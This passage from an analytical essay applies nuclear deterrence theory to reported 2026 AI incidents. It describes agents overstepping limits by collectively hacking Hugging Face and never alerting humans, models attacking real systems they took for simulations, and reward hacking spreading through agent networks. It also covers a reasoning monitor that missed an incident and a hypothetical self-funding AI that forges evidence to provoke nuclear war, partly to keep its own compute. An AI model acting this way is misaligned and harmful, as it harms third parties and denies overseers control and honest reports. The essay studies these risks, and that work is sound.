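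The agents made things worse by trying to get around a safeguard that didn't exist. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted it. But they had read a paper about the exercises and believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fake the record of their work or learn more about the scorer, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

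The imagined check is the closest thing in this case to a deterrent threat. It seems to have discouraged agents from simply handing in the answer, but it led them to do something much more harmful. A threat against one action can have this effect when an agent still wants the same result and sees another way to get it. However, the agents risked only failing an exercise, and Hugging Face could lock them out but could not retaliate. The attack therefore can't show whether a threat of serious harm would have stopped them.

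After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack quickly rose from about 20% to over 90%. Sometimes the agents gave each other almost no time to object. For example, one proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered.

Humans had more time than that. The main attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face didn't shut out the last agents until 13 July. But the extra time was of little use to OpenAI, which did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

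OpenAI also had a warning on 4 July, when heavy use by agents caused an outage in the software store. The company investigated, worked on a security flaw and replaced the store on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board. By 8 July, agents in the new tests had built more boards, because they still faced the impossible exercises and shared store that had led agents to create the earlier one. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes, so their findings can't show whether conflicting goals inside the company contributed, as Sagan might suspect.

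Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. These agents mostly thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, whereas soldiers may hide a problem because they fear blame.

Some agents still showed restraint. One refused to join the attack. Another asked the board whether it should email a researcher to request access to private data, and accepted a veto from an agent that considered this manipulative. The agent that asked and the agent that vetoed the email were probably both involved in the wider attack, however.

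The agents also responded to losses, though not as a government would. When one agent tried a dangerous experiment on its own system and never returned, others warned against repeating it and became much more cautious. But some agents gathered information for the group even though it meant giving up their own chance of passing, often because they thought they had already spoiled that chance. Threatening to shut down one copy may therefore do little to deter it if it has nothing left to lose or cares more about the group's success.

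The investigation was also vulnerable to shared faults. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. The copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. The investigators couldn't rule out that the copies had misled them, so the agents' motives are less certain than the fact that they attacked.

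### Models that took the internet for a simulation

Unlike the controllers in 1962, who mistook a simulated attack for a real one, several of Anthropic's models mistook real attacks for simulated ones in 2026. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each copy worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

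Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly said it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a full replica. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but that may have been luck, since it usually kept attacking when the researchers reran parts of the test.

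In July, Anthropic described the incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that allowed them to carry on. When researchers reran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same computer output without the earlier part of the task were much more likely to recognize a real system. The model could apparently interpret the signs, but did so poorly while pursuing a goal.

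This suggests that a second copy of a model can be a useful check on the first if it isn't shown the first's reasoning. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

The configuration error can't be the whole explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. In a simulated version of the original exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

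One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, so the company couldn't learn from it before then. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The victims here could not retaliate against the models either, so these incidents are evidence about accidents, not deterrence. But the same misreading could make deterrence fail. Suppose an agent gains 5 from an attack because it gets credit for the task whether or not its surroundings are real. If they are real, it also has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 to retaliation, which is an expected loss of 10. An agent that is sure its surroundings are real should hold back, but one that thinks there is a 60% chance of a simulation expects to lose only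 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it attacks.

| Loss from retaliation | Chance of a simulation above which the agent attacks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% |

Deadlier weapons can therefore restrain an agent that is unsure whether it is in a simulation, but they have no effect on one that is certain.

### Cheating that spreads

Wijk and colleagues saw agents follow each other into the attack, but they couldn't change what each agent had seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a milder form of misconduct in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so they could pass it only by cheating. Their instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

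| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A team record containing a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A team record containing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but many agents copied the rejected ones. As with the bomber over Thule, the safeguard had a flaw, because the record of the rejection also showed how to cheat. But rejection wasn't much of a punishment, since correct code failed the faulty test too and an agent had little to lose by copying. Vaid's results can't show whether a harsher penalty would have worked better.

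Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after the first sign of spread, 30% of the agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. Warnings worked even better in some small teams with one cheater, where 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

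How far the cheating spread depended heavily on the task and the model. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments that included it. In all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

An agent that shows restraint when tested alone may not show it in a group. A larger group is also more likely to include an agent that attacks first. If each of 1,200 agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, the chance that at least one did would be 70%, and others might then copy it. Vaid tested only programming problems and usually planted the first cheat, so the experiments don't show that attacks spread as easily as cheats, though the Hugging Face case suggests that they can.

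### War set off by a third party

Sagan worried about the organizations that handle nuclear weapons. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) argues that an AI system with no weapons and no connection to anyone else's could deliberately provoke a war between two nuclear states. The system would earn enough money to pay for its own computing and so keep running without human help. Strategists call a nuclear war catalytic if a third party deliberately provokes it, and they have usually imagined that party as a smaller state, an ally or a terrorist group.

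Panda imagines such a system posing online as an independent analyst with an excellent record. In a crisis, it publishes fabricated evidence that one side has moved its warheads, and the other side puts its forces on higher alert. The system could also forge messages between governments or make a cyberattack look like the work of one of them. It might do this without aiming for war, if two rival governments were about to restrict the computers it ran on and a crisis between them gave it some advantage.

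An agent that can do this has a destructive capability as large as the arsenals it can set off, even though it owns nothing dangerous. It is also hard to deter. A threat to retaliate works only if the attacker expects to be identified, so if there is no chance of that, a harsher punishment makes no difference. Retaliation is also harder to threaten because an agent that can move between computers has no cities to target.

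The possibility of a hidden third party also weakens deterrence between the two states. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 10% chance that state B secretly attacks state A's computers and a 1% chance that a third party does. If an attack happens, A can be about 91% sure that B was responsible. If AI agents raise the chance of a third-party attack to 10%, A can be only 50% sure. A is then less likely to punish B for an attack it didn't carry out, but B can also attack and let an agent take the blame.

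Deadlier weapons can make this worse. Government A might retaliate when it is 80% sure of the attacker if a war would do 100 units of damage, but demand 95% certainty if a war would do 1,000. At the higher threshold, B could expect to escape punishment even if third-party attacks were rare.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked partly through a compromised computer that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. Attacking through a third party's computer can lead the victim to suspect the wrong party. The agents also had trouble identifying each other. One accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that it hadn't intended. Some then started signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. Governments could also use signatures to recognize forged messages in a crisis, but this wouldn't help them identify an attacker who left no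 signature.

None of the agents in the 2026 incidents came close to the system Panda describes. OpenAI's agents depended on the company's computers, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. Some of Panda's scenarios also require governments to be fairly easy to fool. The false analyst, for example, would be less likely to succeed if intelligence agencies used equally capable AI to check its evidence. But discovering the agent might not end the crisis, because a frightened government could still conclude that its rival was controlling the agent.
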